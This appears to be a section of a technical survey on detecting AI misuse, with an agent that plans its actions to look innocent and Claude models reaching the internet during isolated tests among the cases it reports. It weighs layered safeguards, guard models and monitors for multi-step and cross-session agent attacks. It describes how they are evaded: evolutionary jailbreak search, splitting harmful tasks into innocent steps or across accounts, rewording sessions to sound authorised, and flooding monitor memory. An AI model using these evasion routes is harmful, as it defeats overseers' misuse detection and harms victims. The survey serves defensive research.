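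In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this for language models by putting seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. The safeguards were two filters for odd-looking text, two probes, a guard model (a classifier with 8 billion parameters), an instruction that primes the model to refuse, and a wrapper that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. The attacker knew each defence and used an evolutionary search to find fluent prompts that got past it.

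Without safeguards, 74% of the attacks succeeded. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then removed the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards together. Tests of each safeguard alone suggested that 47% of attacks would get through all six, but 57% did. The best of the six alone let 65% through. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

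The main reason is that several of the layers did little or nothing against this attacker. One probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the optimised ones. On a shared set of 800 attack prompts, four of the seven safeguards let at least 770 through unchanged. Different safeguards often missed the same prompts, but their misses overlapped no more than the results of two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model. Most of the overlap disappeared once Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how readily the undefended model gave each kind of harmful answer, much as the older theory would predict.

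The combined safeguards refused more harmless prompts than their separate results suggested. The model alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts chosen because they resembled harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The formulas at the start of this section don't account for this because they assume that each check reads the original request, while some of these safeguards change the prompt or the conditions for answering it before the next one runs.

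These rates come from a weak model and an unusually well-informed attacker, and they do not carry over to a commercial system. Anthropic's probe and text classifier, for instance, did catch more together than either did alone. But a provider that tests its layers one at a time and multiplies the results could be wrong in the same direction, underestimating both how many attacks get through and how many harmless users are refused. It has to test the assembled system, and against more than one kind of attacker. When the researchers switched to an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%.

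Two checks can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading material. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes a monitor that flagged 1% of a Claude model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The reasoning had apparently misled the monitor. A second monitor given the same reasoning might well be misled too. A monitor that saw only the actions would fail for different reasons.

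### Choosing a check with different weaknesses

The two monitors that rank highest individually may not make the best pair. Adding a monitor that catches 70% of attacks to one that catches 90% can help more than adding a second 90% monitor, if the 70% monitor catches the attacks the first one misses. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, since an average over all attacks doesn't show which types each detector misses.

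*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* shows how large these gaps can be. In January and February 2025, researchers at CeSIA, an AI safety organisation, ran BELLS, a benchmark they had built. It had 990 direct prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks. They compared specialised filters on the market with general models simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

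The general models did better than the filters. Many of the filters reacted to the form of a jailbreak instead of the request inside it, and would flag a hot chocolate recipe in a jailbreak template. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught no requests written in base64, a common way of encoding text.

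The comparison was somewhat unfair to these two products, which were designed to detect jailbreaks, not harmful content in general. The researchers reply that a deployed filter has to handle whatever it receives. They tested only a handful of products and none of the large providers' own classifiers, and both filters and general models have changed a lot since then. Specialisation also does not always fail, since the guard model that provided nearly all the protection in the Vicuna tests was a specialised classifier.

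BELLS also found that, on about 30% of prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet either answered a question that it classified as harmful when asked to classify it, or refused one that it classified as harmless. Asking the model separately whether a prompt is harmful can therefore catch some of what refusal training misses, without a second model.

A second check can also target a known gap in the first. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for rules that a company wants to enforce but that its classifier never learned in training. In the best of its tests, the added check caught 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had passed. Because such a check adds flags, its false positives add to the classifier's.

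*CorrectGuard* (2026) instead trains models to predict when a guardrail's verdict is wrong. These models could spot errors on a dataset left out of their training. However, using their predictions to overturn verdicts improves on the guardrail's own accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

### Asking the same monitor again

A language model may give different verdicts on the same text. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts favors whichever one the model gives most often, right or wrong. If a monitor flags a particular harmful request 70% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts will flag it 84% of the time. But if the monitor flags the request only 30% of the time, the majority will flag it just 16% of the time. Voting would almost never flag a request disguised in an unfamiliar way that the monitor catches 5% of the time.

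The provider could flag a request if any of the five verdicts is positive. This would catch the disguised request 23% of the time but, like the either-fires rule, would also raise more false alarms. A harmless request with a random 1% chance of a false alarm on each check would have a nearly 5% chance of being flagged.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model judge whether the responses in their tests were harmful. When they gave the judge the same text twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases, so they asked five times and took the majority verdict. One of the researchers also labelled 80 responses on which all five verdicts had agreed, without seeing those verdicts, and matched the model on only 63 (79%). Five identical verdicts leave little room for random error, so most of the disagreement must be systematic. A single annotator can also be wrong, but this one gave the same answer 93%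 of the time when relabelling some responses later.

Combining votes from different models is more likely to help than repeating the same model, because different models may make different systematic errors. The BELLS researchers combined GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 and detected 94% of harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model. The test used only 100 prompts, some of them harmless, so the improvement amounts to a few prompts at most.

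### When the attacker tries again

Repeated attempts by an attacker also give the monitor more chances. If it has a 30% chance of catching each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. That helps the provider only if it can tell that the attempts belong together. If all ten come from one account, a single flag can lead a reviewer to the other nine. If they come from ten accounts, the monitor will flag about three, and a reviewer can't use those flags to find the other seven.

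The attempts may not be independent either. An attacker who has found a disguise that the monitor consistently misses can use it ten times without being flagged.

According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Anthropic's enterprise monitoring links attempts. Linking attempts lets false alarms accumulate along with real ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a business that runs 1,000 harmless sessions a day will collect about ten flags a day, so a provider has to compare an account's flags with its volume of traffic before treating them as evidence.

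### Estimating what every check missed

All of these calculations depend on the checks' recall, which nobody knows in deployment. Providers usually measure a monitor against another classifier. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. On Fable 5, the system identifies 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

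The 78% is the share of the expensive classifier's flags that Claude's assessment also caught, not its recall on all harmful conversations. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. Claude's assessment would then catch 62% of harmful conversations if it caught none of those the classifier missed, and 82% if it caught all of them. Both checks probably miss the same well-disguised requests, so the true figure is more likely to be towards the lower end.

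Reading a random sample of unflagged traffic would avoid the problem, but harmful sessions are too rare for this to be practical. In the cascade example, 14 or 15 harmful sessions remain among almost a million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 69,000 sessions to expect to find a harmful one.

A provider can also test whether a search finds cases it already knows about. Anthropic did this after Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were meant to have no connection. It searched 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that caught only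 half of such incidents would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find.

The overlap between two checks gives another estimate. Suppose one monitor finds 400 harmful sessions, another finds 300, and 240 appear on both lists. The second monitor found 240 of the first one's 400, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all harmful sessions, its 300 finds imply a total of 500:

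estimated total = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500

The two lists contain 460 different sessions. One monitor alone flagged 160, the other alone flagged 60, and both flagged 240. These counts give an estimate of about 40 more sessions that both monitors missed. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking animals, releasing them and counting how many they catch again. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the version for two inspectors who check the same goods.

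The method works only if the flagged sessions are real cases, so a provider has to remove false alarms first. If 80 of the 160 sessions that only the first monitor flagged were harmless, the estimated total would fall to 400 and the number missed to 20. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease a registry has missed, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to diagnostic signals that are sometimes wrong.

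Shared blind spots push the estimate the other way and are harder to correct. In the earlier example, two checks each miss 10% of harmful sessions, and a common cause defeats both in 5% of cases. Out of 1,000 harmful sessions, each check finds 900, and about 853 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 900 × 900 / 853, or about 950. Together the checks have found 947, so the provider would conclude that they missed about three, when they actually missed 53. The estimate leaves out the 50 sessions in the shared blind spot because they appear on neither list.

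The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and adding a third monitor of the same kind would do little to improve it. A list from outside the monitoring system, such as victim reports, would be more informative. If victims reported 50 harmful sessions and the monitors had flagged only ten of them, the provider would have good reason to doubt that its monitors were missing only three in a thousand.

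## Can a monitor follow harm that builds up during a long agent task?

An agent may send dozens of messages and tool calls in one session. A filter that judges each one separately can pass them all even though the session as a whole does harm. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks of this kind for agents that operate a computer. Each task splits a harmful aim into steps that look like routine debugging or maintenance. The researchers gave four guard models the instructions for the first step, then for the first two, and so on.

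No guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks when it saw only the first step. When the guards saw all the steps, the best of them, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27%. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. A bigger guard of the same type would therefore probably not help much. The agents carried out much of the harm. In an agent framework called IFlow, a judge model rated 23% of runs harmful after the first step and 68% after the third.

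The figures show that the instructions alone reveal little about the harm. The guard models read only those instructions, not what the agents did with them. The test also included no harmless tasks, so there is no false-positive rate to compare with the 27%.

A monitor that reads only the agent's actions can miss harm because low-level actions carry little context. A command that copies pictures into another folder is the same whether the user is making a backup or preparing to steal them. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) had agents attempt 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall, on an isolated computer with a language model monitoring them. The monitors' average accuracy was 77%, and they were worse at catching these tasks than at catching the harmful prompts people typically send to chatbots.

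In that example, a monitor that read only the commands missed the copying, while one that also read the task instruction and the agent's reasoning flagged it. But the instruction called the transfer stealthy and unauthorized, which a real thief would be unlikely to do. The extra text moderately improved detection for most of the agents tested.

Summaries helped more, improving detection by up to 13%. A language model summarized each interaction separately and then combined the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. The gain was larger with a stronger monitor. Tian and colleagues counted only the malicious tasks that their monitors caught, so the summaries may also have raised more false alarms.

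### Rereading the conversation at every step

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation each time something is added. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight version in June 2025 as a defence against decomposition. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, a language model reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and halts the run once the estimate passes a threshold. Small models with well-designed prompts did better at this than reasoning models and cost much less.

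The rereading itself is expensive. A monitor that checks each message of a 30-message run separately reads 30 messages. A sequential monitor reads one message, then two, then three, and so on:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 30 = 30 × 31 / 2 = 465

For messages of equal length, that means the monitor reads more than 15 times as much text, and the ratio grows with the length of the run. Asking the monitor to reason step by step takes even more compute. When Pramod and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6 as the monitor, it wrote 38 to 113 times as much text and became slightly less accurate. Gemma 4 became slightly more accurate, with a similar increase in compute.

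Chen and colleagues tested their monitor on lists of user requests in which the user was always the adversary. Researchers had mostly studied planted instructions separately.

### The harm window

The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 puts both threats in the same format. It contains about 6,200 traces, which are transcripts of everything that passed between a user, an agent and its tools:

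| Type of trace | Number |
|---|---|
| Harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests | 582 |
| Ordinary multi-step tasks, for comparison | 583 |
| Harmful tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Copies of harmful traces in which the agent refuses partway | 1,644 |
| Runs with an instruction planted in a tool's output | 2,828 |

The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of the runs that contain one. In the other 947, it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, and these runs count as harmless.

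In both kinds of attack, the harm happens only when the agent acts, so the researchers date it by the agent's messages. They mark three points in each harmful trace. The evidence onset, E, is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. The goal onset, O, is the first in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal. The execution onset, O(exec), is the first tool call at or after O. The harm window runs from the first of these points to the last:

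W = [E, O(exec)]

In one trace of 72 messages, the user has the agent research a company, draft an email in the name of its IT department and open an email account, with unrelated requests in between. The email is a trick to collect passwords, but at message 14 it is only a draft. The window opens at message 25, when the agent says it will send the email to the company's staff. The agent then collects the passwords that come back, logs in as an employee and gathers financial documents. At message 67 it says it will mail a summary to an outside address, and the window closes at message 68, when it does so.

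A monitor gets credit if its first flag on this trace falls from message 25 to message 68. A first flag on the draft is too early, and one at message 71 is too late. Credit is all or nothing, so a first flag at message 67 earns as much as one at message 25, even though by message 67 the agent has stolen passwords and broken into an employee's account.

This window is unusually long. The median is 10 messages for split-up tasks and only two for planted instructions, where the agent makes the tool call as soon as it decides to obey.

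### Judging the action or the words

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitor set-ups, most of them general language models with different prompts. The main comparison was between two sequential monitors that read the same conversation. The content-based monitor rated how malicious the user's tasks were, taken together. The action-based monitor rated how malicious the agent's latest action was, using the rest of the conversation only as context.

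The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1 and a coin flip has 0.5. Each trace's score is the highest that any of its messages received. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the results were:

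| Monitor | Reads | AUC, split-up tasks | AUC, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | The agent's latest message | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Content-based sequential | The whole conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Action-based sequential | The whole conversation | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | Quotes picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The content-based monitor was the best of the four on split-up tasks but close to chance on planted instructions. Every run in the second test, including the harmless ones, contains a planted instruction, so a monitor that rates the words gives a high score whether or not the agent obeys the instruction. The content-based monitor gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless runs, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below 63%.

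Another pair of prompts supports this explanation. The researchers took one of Chen and colleagues' prompts, added the agent's messages to what the monitor read, and asked about the agent's latest action instead of the purpose of the requests. On planted instructions, these changes raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.85 with Gemma 4 and from 0.62 to 0.99 with Qwen3.6.

The content-based monitor's failure depends partly on what the benchmark counts as harmless. An email with a planted instruction is an attack even if the agent ignores it, and a provider might well want to know about it. But blocking the run would punish a user whose agent had behaved correctly. *StepGuard* (2026) gives each run one label for the agent's behaviour and another for the source of the risk. An agent that reads but ignores a malicious instruction therefore counts as safe, and the instruction still appears in the record.

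An action-based monitor does not have to identify the adversary. If an agent forwards a mailbox to a stranger, the action is the same whether the mailbox's owner was tricked or a thief gave the order, so the provider can block it in either case.

Reading the conversation helps a monitor even when it judges only the action. At a false-positive rate of no more than 10%, the single-message monitor caught 78% of split-up tasks, and the action-based sequential monitor caught 94%. Even the 78% is far above the guard models' results on AgentHazard. The two tests used different tasks and models, but a likely reason for the gap is that an agent eventually has to do something recognisably harmful, even if no request mentions it.

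Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only one to five percentage points here, although Chen and colleagues had found that it made detection harder.

The size of the monitor mattered more for planted instructions than for split-up tasks. On split-up tasks, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.90 when it judged actions, compared with 0.95 for a 27-billion-parameter version. On planted instructions, the smaller model had an AUC of 0.81 and the larger one 0.98.

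The guard models have no category for planted instructions, and their results reflect this. Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on split-up tasks and 0.80 on planted instructions. Replacing its list of harms with the benchmark's own policy slightly improved the AUC on split-up tasks but did not change it on planted instructions.

### When the action looks right as well

Sometimes an action is harmful only because of a detail elsewhere in the run. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, give the example of an agent that pays the right vendor the right amount, although the user had authorized only a review of the invoice. To isolate this type of harm, they used pairs of runs with identical messages and final actions. The runs differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, and that difference made one of the calls unsafe.

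Three guard models ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a simple linear readout of their activations at a middle layer put the unsafe run first in up to 94% of pairs. That signal had faded by the final layer, from which a guard model produces its verdict. The activation direction for unsafe tool use was also almost unrelated to the one for harmful content, so a probe trained on harmful content can't be relied on to detect unsafe tool use.

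Jiao and Anderson built a monitor from such readouts. On six benchmarks it scored 86 on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives safe and unsafe runs equal weight, and the best guard model scored 62. But the monitor had trained on other examples from the same benchmarks, and when the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, its lead shrank to 66 against 61. It also rates runs after they are complete, so the test does not show whether it could stop an action in time.

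### Flags that come too early

A monitor can have a high AUC and still flag harm at the wrong time, because a flag anywhere in a harmful run counts toward the score. This matters little for planted instructions, where the action-based monitor put its first flag inside the window in 95% of cases. On split-up tasks, the action-based monitors did so in only 33% to 50% of cases.

Even these figures are somewhat generous. Pramod and colleagues picked each monitor's best threshold on the same traces that they used to measure its timing. When they set the thresholds beforehand, using separate harmless traces, the first flags on split-up tasks fell as follows:

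| Monitor | Before the window | Inside | After | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Content-based sequential | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Action-based sequential | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

Nearly all the lost credit comes from flags raised too early, and late flags are rare. The single-message monitor misses far more harm than the action-based sequential monitor but times its flags better, probably because it has no history that could trigger an early flag. Extract-and-evaluate had the best timing. It uses one model call to pick out suspicious quotes and a second to judge only those quotes and the original task.

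The 4% figure understates the content-based monitor's performance, because the monitor often flags the user's request one message before the agent commits to it, and the window includes only the agent's side. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share inside the window rose from 4% to 16%, still below the action-based monitor's 21%.

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags to find out what had triggered them. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or looking for someone's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the labels were slightly late. Only one was a plain mistake. Most people would want a monitor to stop the password scam at the draft, so the low timing scores are due as much to where the window starts as to the monitors.

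The start of the window is also hard to determine. A language model chose it for each trace, and when a model from another company relabelled 40 of the traces, the two labels marked the same message in 27. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the monitors' scores at their best thresholds by 14 to 27 percentage points.

But harmful and harmless work look most alike during preparation. A security trainer also drafts fake IT emails. In the benchmark, a flagged draft belongs to a run that later causes harm, whereas in real traffic most such drafts would lead to no harm.

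### Requests that the agent refuses

The benchmark includes altered copies of harmful traces, in which the agent refuses partway, to test whether a monitor responds to what the agent does. Each copy is identical to the original until the agent refuses. If it refuses at the first harmful step, it has done no harm, so the benchmark counts any flag as a false positive.

At thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, the action-based monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these copies with most of the models tested. The flags came during the preparation, and almost never at the refusal itself. The content-based monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the copies with nearly every model and typically scored the refusal between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines a request because it looks like fraud, the refusal is itself evidence that the conversation is about fraud.

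How much these flags matter depends on what they trigger. Blocking the run achieves nothing because the agent was about to stop anyway, and each flag takes reviewer time away from attacks in progress. But the user did ask for help with something harmful, which may be worth recording against the account.

### Training a monitor to wait

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to time its interventions. The training data labels three steps in each harmful run: the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step where intervening can still prevent the harm. Training rewards the monitor for letting the agent continue while no risk is visible, pausing it to ask a question once there is some, and stopping it when the harm is about to happen. The monitor also learns from its false alarms by writing rules for when an apparent violation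 is harmless.

The researchers tested this monitor (StepSafe) and others on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. They counted a harmful run as missed if the monitor had not intervened by the last step at which it could prevent the harm.

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 12% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 22% | 25% |
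| StepSafe, smaller version | 28% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 19% |
| AgentDoG | 8% | 59% |

The two StepSafe models have only 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one misses about as much harm as Claude Sonnet 5 but interrupts twice as many safe runs. AgentDoG, a guard model trained to assess complete runs, misses the least harm because it flags more than half of everything it checks. In a separate analysis of timing, the smaller StepSafe model first intervened at the last possible step or one step earlier in 59% of harmful runs. It intervened before then in about 20%, and too late or not at all in 21%.

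Asking the user about an action is much less disruptive than stopping the run, and it works well against planted instructions. The owner of a mailbox, for example, can say that they never wanted their email forwarded. Asking is of little use when the user is the adversary, because they will approve the action. The monitor can flag an action without knowing who is behind it, but the value of the user's answer depends on whether the user is the adversary.

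*SafetyDrift* (2026) tries to predict violations. It treats a run as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one, and calculates how likely the run is to end in a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations with a false-positive rate of 11.8%, and gave warning 3.7 steps ahead on average. In the paper's opening example, which involves no adversary, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback for the team, and the agent emails everyone the raw customer records.

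### Invented traces and real attackers

A monitor that blocks on its own would need a false-positive rate well below the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allowed, which is often not achievable. The researchers examined three of the monitors on both kinds of attack, with Gemma 4 as the model. In five of the six combinations, no threshold kept false positives within 2%, because too many harmless runs had the highest score.

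The traces are also synthetic. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of the split-up tasks and invented the results of its tool calls. It was given the attacker's goal, which could have made the agent's behaviour more revealing than it would be in practice. The researchers checked this by regenerating 50 harmful traces without giving Gemma the goal. The content-based monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, so access to the goal does not seem to explain the results.

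Determined evasion is a more serious gap. In a small experiment, Pramod and colleagues had a language model reword traces that the monitor had caught. The model had up to five attempts at each trace and was told why its last attempt had failed. At its 10% threshold, the action-based monitor missed none of 40 reworded traces with planted instructions and one of 40 with split-up tasks. But the monitor judged the agent's actions, and the attacking model could change only the wording around them.

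An attacker who can choose the actions does much better. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent is the adversary and plans its actions to look innocent. Twenty of these attacks evaded a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6, with a false-positive rate of 1%, in all ten trials. A person misusing an agent has less control, since the agent may refuse or give the plan away, but the person can start again and steer it differently. Recorded traces cannot show how often such a person would succeed.

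## How can harm be found when it is split across sessions and accounts?

A monitor that follows an agent through one session has no record of earlier sessions, but the user keeps everything the agent produced. An attacker can therefore request each piece of a harmful program in a separate session and combine the pieces afterwards.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a harmful task helps an attacker. They divided two tasks, a phishing attack and a simple incendiary device, into small steps with innocent explanations. Nine models received the steps in one message, in successive messages of one conversation, or each in a new session. An attempt counted as a success if it yielded at least half of the items on a checklist for the task. On average, the success rate rose from 19% with one message to 26% with one conversation and 37% with separate sessions. The effect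 varied a lot between models, and splitting made no meaningful difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Splitting also lets an attacker with a weak model use the knowledge of a strong one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compiled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that small open models usually got wrong and well-guarded models refused. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A small model got 51% right by breaking each question into harmless-looking ones, putting those to GPT-5 and working out an answer from the replies.

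### Remembering what an account has asked

A provider can respond with a stateful monitor, which stores earlier traffic and uses it to assess new traffic. The simplest kind keeps each account's history and has a language model read it. A busy account soon has more history than the model can read at every request, so the provider has to choose what to keep.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues stored each account's most suspicious prompts rather than its latest ones. A classifier scored each prompt as it arrived, and the system kept the 30 highest-scoring prompts from a history of up to 400. A second model read those 30 and decided whether the account was harmful. If the system kept only the latest prompts, an attacker could space out the harmful ones with harmless ones until the earlier pieces dropped out. With this store, a harmless prompt can push out a harmful one only by scoring higher.

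The store raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the reader, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with an 8-billion-parameter guard model, although that model was trained on the same kind of attack. Recognising a pattern across thirty prompts seems to require a more capable model than judging a single prompt.

The researchers also varied how thinly an attacker spread the harmful prompts, from one in 10 down to one in 4,000. At thresholds that caught 90% of the harm, the precision of a monitor that checked single prompts fell from 16% to almost zero, while that of a monitor that used stored history stayed between 13% and 19%. Stored history therefore made the monitor much less sensitive to dilution, but more than four in five of its flags were still wrong.

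### Why reading everything does not work either

Models can now read very long texts, so a provider might give one the complete log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions and mixed with harmless sessions. Another 28 scenarios contained no attack, but half of them resembled one. In some of these, a long run of routine approvals ended with a request for one more.

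Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each scenario in three ways: one session at a time, as a full log, and as a list of up to 50 entries that a ranking program had picked as the most notable. Azarafrooz then made a harder version of the attacks by having a stronger model reword the sessions that Sonnet had flagged when reading them individually. The new wording made the sessions sound like authorised work but kept the web addresses, file paths and other concrete details.

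| What the model read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| The 50-entry list | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The drop from 26 to 14 in the first row is expected, because the attacks were reworded specifically to get past that check. Sonnet also missed half of the reworded attacks when it read the full log, although the log contained all the evidence and the longest log took up only 15% of the text that Sonnet can read at once. A model that can read more text would therefore not necessarily do better. In six of the missed attacks, Sonnet had flagged a session when reading it alone but did not flag the same session in the full log, apparently because most of what surrounded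 it looked like routine work.

Reading the full log still exposed five of the 12 attacks in which no session looked harmful by itself. But the samples are small, and Azarafrooz warns that the margins of error are wider than most of the differences between the three methods. All the models also came from one company, and nobody had tuned their prompts. The test is better evidence for choosing what the model reads than for any particular detection rate.

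Rereading the short list also takes a lot of computation, because its order keeps changing and a language model can reuse its earlier work on a text only up to the first change. In this test, on average, only 44% of the list stayed in place from one check to the next.

Any monitor that reads across sessions also gives the attacker a new target. Fragments that look harmless in separate sessions can combine in the log into an instruction to the monitor. The attacker can also add a final session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorised security drill. If the monitor withdraws its alarm because of such a claim, Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed, since the monitor cannot check whether the claim is true.

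### Counting the components an account has collected

The rewording worked because Sonnet was reading what users wrote, and users can give any reason for a request. Isak and Dressman designed their monitor, Magnet, to examine the model's outputs instead of users' reasons.

Experts first draw up a list of attacks and the components that each one requires. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's side and marks which components it supplied. The result is a row of ones and zeros, v. Magnet merges an account's rows by logical OR, which puts a one in the total wherever any session has a one:

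V = v(1) OR v(2) OR … OR v(n)

It flags the account when V contains a chosen share of the components of any listed attack. Suppose an attack needs components A, B, C and D, component E belongs to a different attack, and the provider flags accounts that hold three of the four:

| Session | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
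| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Account total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the fourth session, the account has components A and C, which are not enough for a flag. The fifth session adds D, and Magnet flags the account. The harmless session 2 and the second copy of A in session 3 don't affect the total. A reviewer can see why Magnet flagged the account because the total lists the three components.

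Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other compressed the history to the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, and a model then judged those together. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The counts in the table are worked out from the published percentages, which fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios:

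| Detector | Recall | Precision | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 126 | 6 |

Looking across sessions made a large difference, whichever of the two methods was used. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the compressed history.

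Magnet's clearer advantage is its resistance to flooding. The researchers copied one session of an attack many times, as an attacker might to fill the monitor's memory. With 25 copies, recall for the compressed history fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Recall for the compressed history held up until there were 20 copies, the number of messages it can keep. Deleting duplicates before filling the memory might therefore solve much of the problem, at least until attackers reword the copies.

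Precision would be far below 95% in real traffic, where attacks are rare. Six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios is a rate of 3.6%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 36,000 of every million innocent accounts. The harmless scenarios also included failed attacks, because Magnet focuses on results and these accounts obtained too little to count as harmful. A provider might still want to know about the attempts.

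Magnet's total never loses a component, which helps it catch slow attacks but also lets mistakes accumulate. Suppose the model wrongly marks each of the four components as present in 1% of harmless sessions, independently. About 2% of harmless accounts would have at least three of the four marked after 20 sessions, and about 91% after 200. Harmless accounts can also accumulate correct marks. Isak and Dressman suggest that a phishing attack might require a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions, and a web developer could collect all three for legitimate work within a year. The provider could let old components expire, but a patient attacker could wait for them to expire.

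Isak and Dressman acknowledge two further limits. Magnet can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, so a new kind of attack would go unnoticed. It also merges sessions by user ID, so an attacker who collects A and B with one account and C and D with another stays below the threshold on both. They suggest merging by payment method, device or network address instead, but did not test this.

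### Grouping conversations by what they are about

When account records don't connect two accounts, the provider can still compare what they ask for. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, and Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and description for analysts to browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

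One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to one automated operation producing spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster held sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their conversations because the meanings were similar.

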